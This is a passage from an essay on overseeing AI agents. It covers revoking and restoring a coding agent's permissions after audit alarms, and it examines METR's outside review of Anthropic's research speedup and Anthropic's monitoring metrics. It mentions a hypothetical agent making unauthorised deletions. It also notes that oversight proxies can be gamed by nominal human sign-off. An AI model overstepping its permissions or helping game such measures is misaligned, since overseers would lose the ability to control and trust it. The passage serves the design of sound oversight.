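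Repeating every test after every small edit would be impractical for a company that updates its agent daily. Shajari suggests recording which evidence depends on which conditions, so that the company reopens only the decisions a change could affect. If the company gives its agent a web browser, for example, it must test again whether the agent can leak customer data, but it need not retest whether the agent can align a heading. After re-examining a permission, the company may conclude that it should stay the same.

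A supplier can change the underlying model without the company knowing. The company can ask for advance notice in its contract and run a fixed set of private tasks every day to catch changes that the supplier didn't announce.

### Taking authority away and giving it back

The coding company can reduce its agent's authority in steps, as Shajari's scheme does with the trading agent. It could limit how many records the agent may change at once, require approval, or let the agent only draft changes for an engineer to make. A modest shortfall in the audit might justify requiring approval, while an unauthorised deletion should immediately restrict the agent to drafting. In either case, the agent or an engineer must be able to complete or reverse any change in progress, because a half-finished database update could do more damage than the fault that set off the alarm.

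Somebody must also be available to take the work back. If approving a change takes five minutes, 1,400 changes a week take about 117 hours, which is roughly full-time work for three engineers. A company that dismissed those engineers when it stopped requiring approval has no safe level of autonomy to return to, and its managers will be under great pressure to explain the alarm away.

Restoring a permission should usually require more evidence than keeping it, because the alarm is itself evidence against the agent. Suppose the company thought there was a 5% chance that the agent had become unreliable. An unreliable agent would set off the weekly alarm half the time, and a sound one would do so 0.5% of the time. After an alarm, the probability that the agent is unreliable is

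(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005) = 0.84

or 84%. One clean audit lowers this only to about 73%, since an unreliable agent also passes half its audits. The company would need seven clean audits in a row to get back below 5%. An agent that has never set off an alarm can therefore keep its permission with one clean audit a week, while the same result should not be enough to restore a permission the agent has lost.

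A higher bar for restoration also stops an agent near the cut-off from losing and regaining its permission every few weeks. Frequent switching would be dangerous because engineers might lose track of whether anyone was checking the changes.

The drawback is that a false alarm is expensive. If each change made without approval saves $10 of an engineer's time, seven weeks of approvals would cost the company $98,000. The company can shorten this period considerably, because engineers are now checking all 1,400 changes a week and can collect the equivalent of seven audits in half a week. Those changes happen under supervision, though, so they are weaker evidence of how the agent behaves alone. If the investigation finds that the graders were wrong, the company can restore the permission at once. If it finds a fault in the agent, the repaired agent is a new version and needs new evidence.

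### Who can do the monitoring

The team that built an agent understands it best but has the most to lose from a bad audit, while an outsider has less at stake but depends on the company for evidence. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of what outside monitors can do. It concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether to give an agent more authority, but both cases require outsiders to decide whether to believe a company's judgment of itself against a threshold.

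According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

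In METR's main estimate, scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

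In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Given so much uncertainty, readers would have learned much more from the estimate and its range than from a statement that the speedup was below two.

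Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but thought the report did not adequately support it.

Readers are less able to check METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material, which is much better than silent deletion. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that they must do so "much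 more than would be ideal".

User reports cannot replace this kind of access. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, because staff may write an experiment in minutes but still wait days for a training run. Similarly, an engineer who saves hours with the coding agent may honestly report that it works well without having seen the faults it introduced.

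#### Anthropic's own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures that outsiders might use for monitoring. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

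Metrics for monitoring the speed of AI development are also proxies, and the easiest one to verify may be the least informative about conduct. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider can count chips but can't tell from the count whether anyone is supervising the agents that use them. The share of research that AI leads is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to decide when AI has stopped collaborating and started leading. If an agreement between developers capped that share at 30%, a company could stay under the cap by having a researcher sign off on decisions the model had made. A measure of oversight that counted approvals would have the same weakness.

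Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations verify its practices and monitor these figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which has begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. But an evaluator that takes no money still depends on the company for access, and may worry that a harsh report will reduce that access in future. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator or a contract guaranteed their access for several years.

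The coding company can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. It could appoint an auditor who doesn't report to the agent's product manager, and let them choose the sample and see the raw logs. If the company withholds evidence, the auditor should be free to tell its directors. The auditor should also be able to suspend a permission without first persuading the team that wants to keep it.
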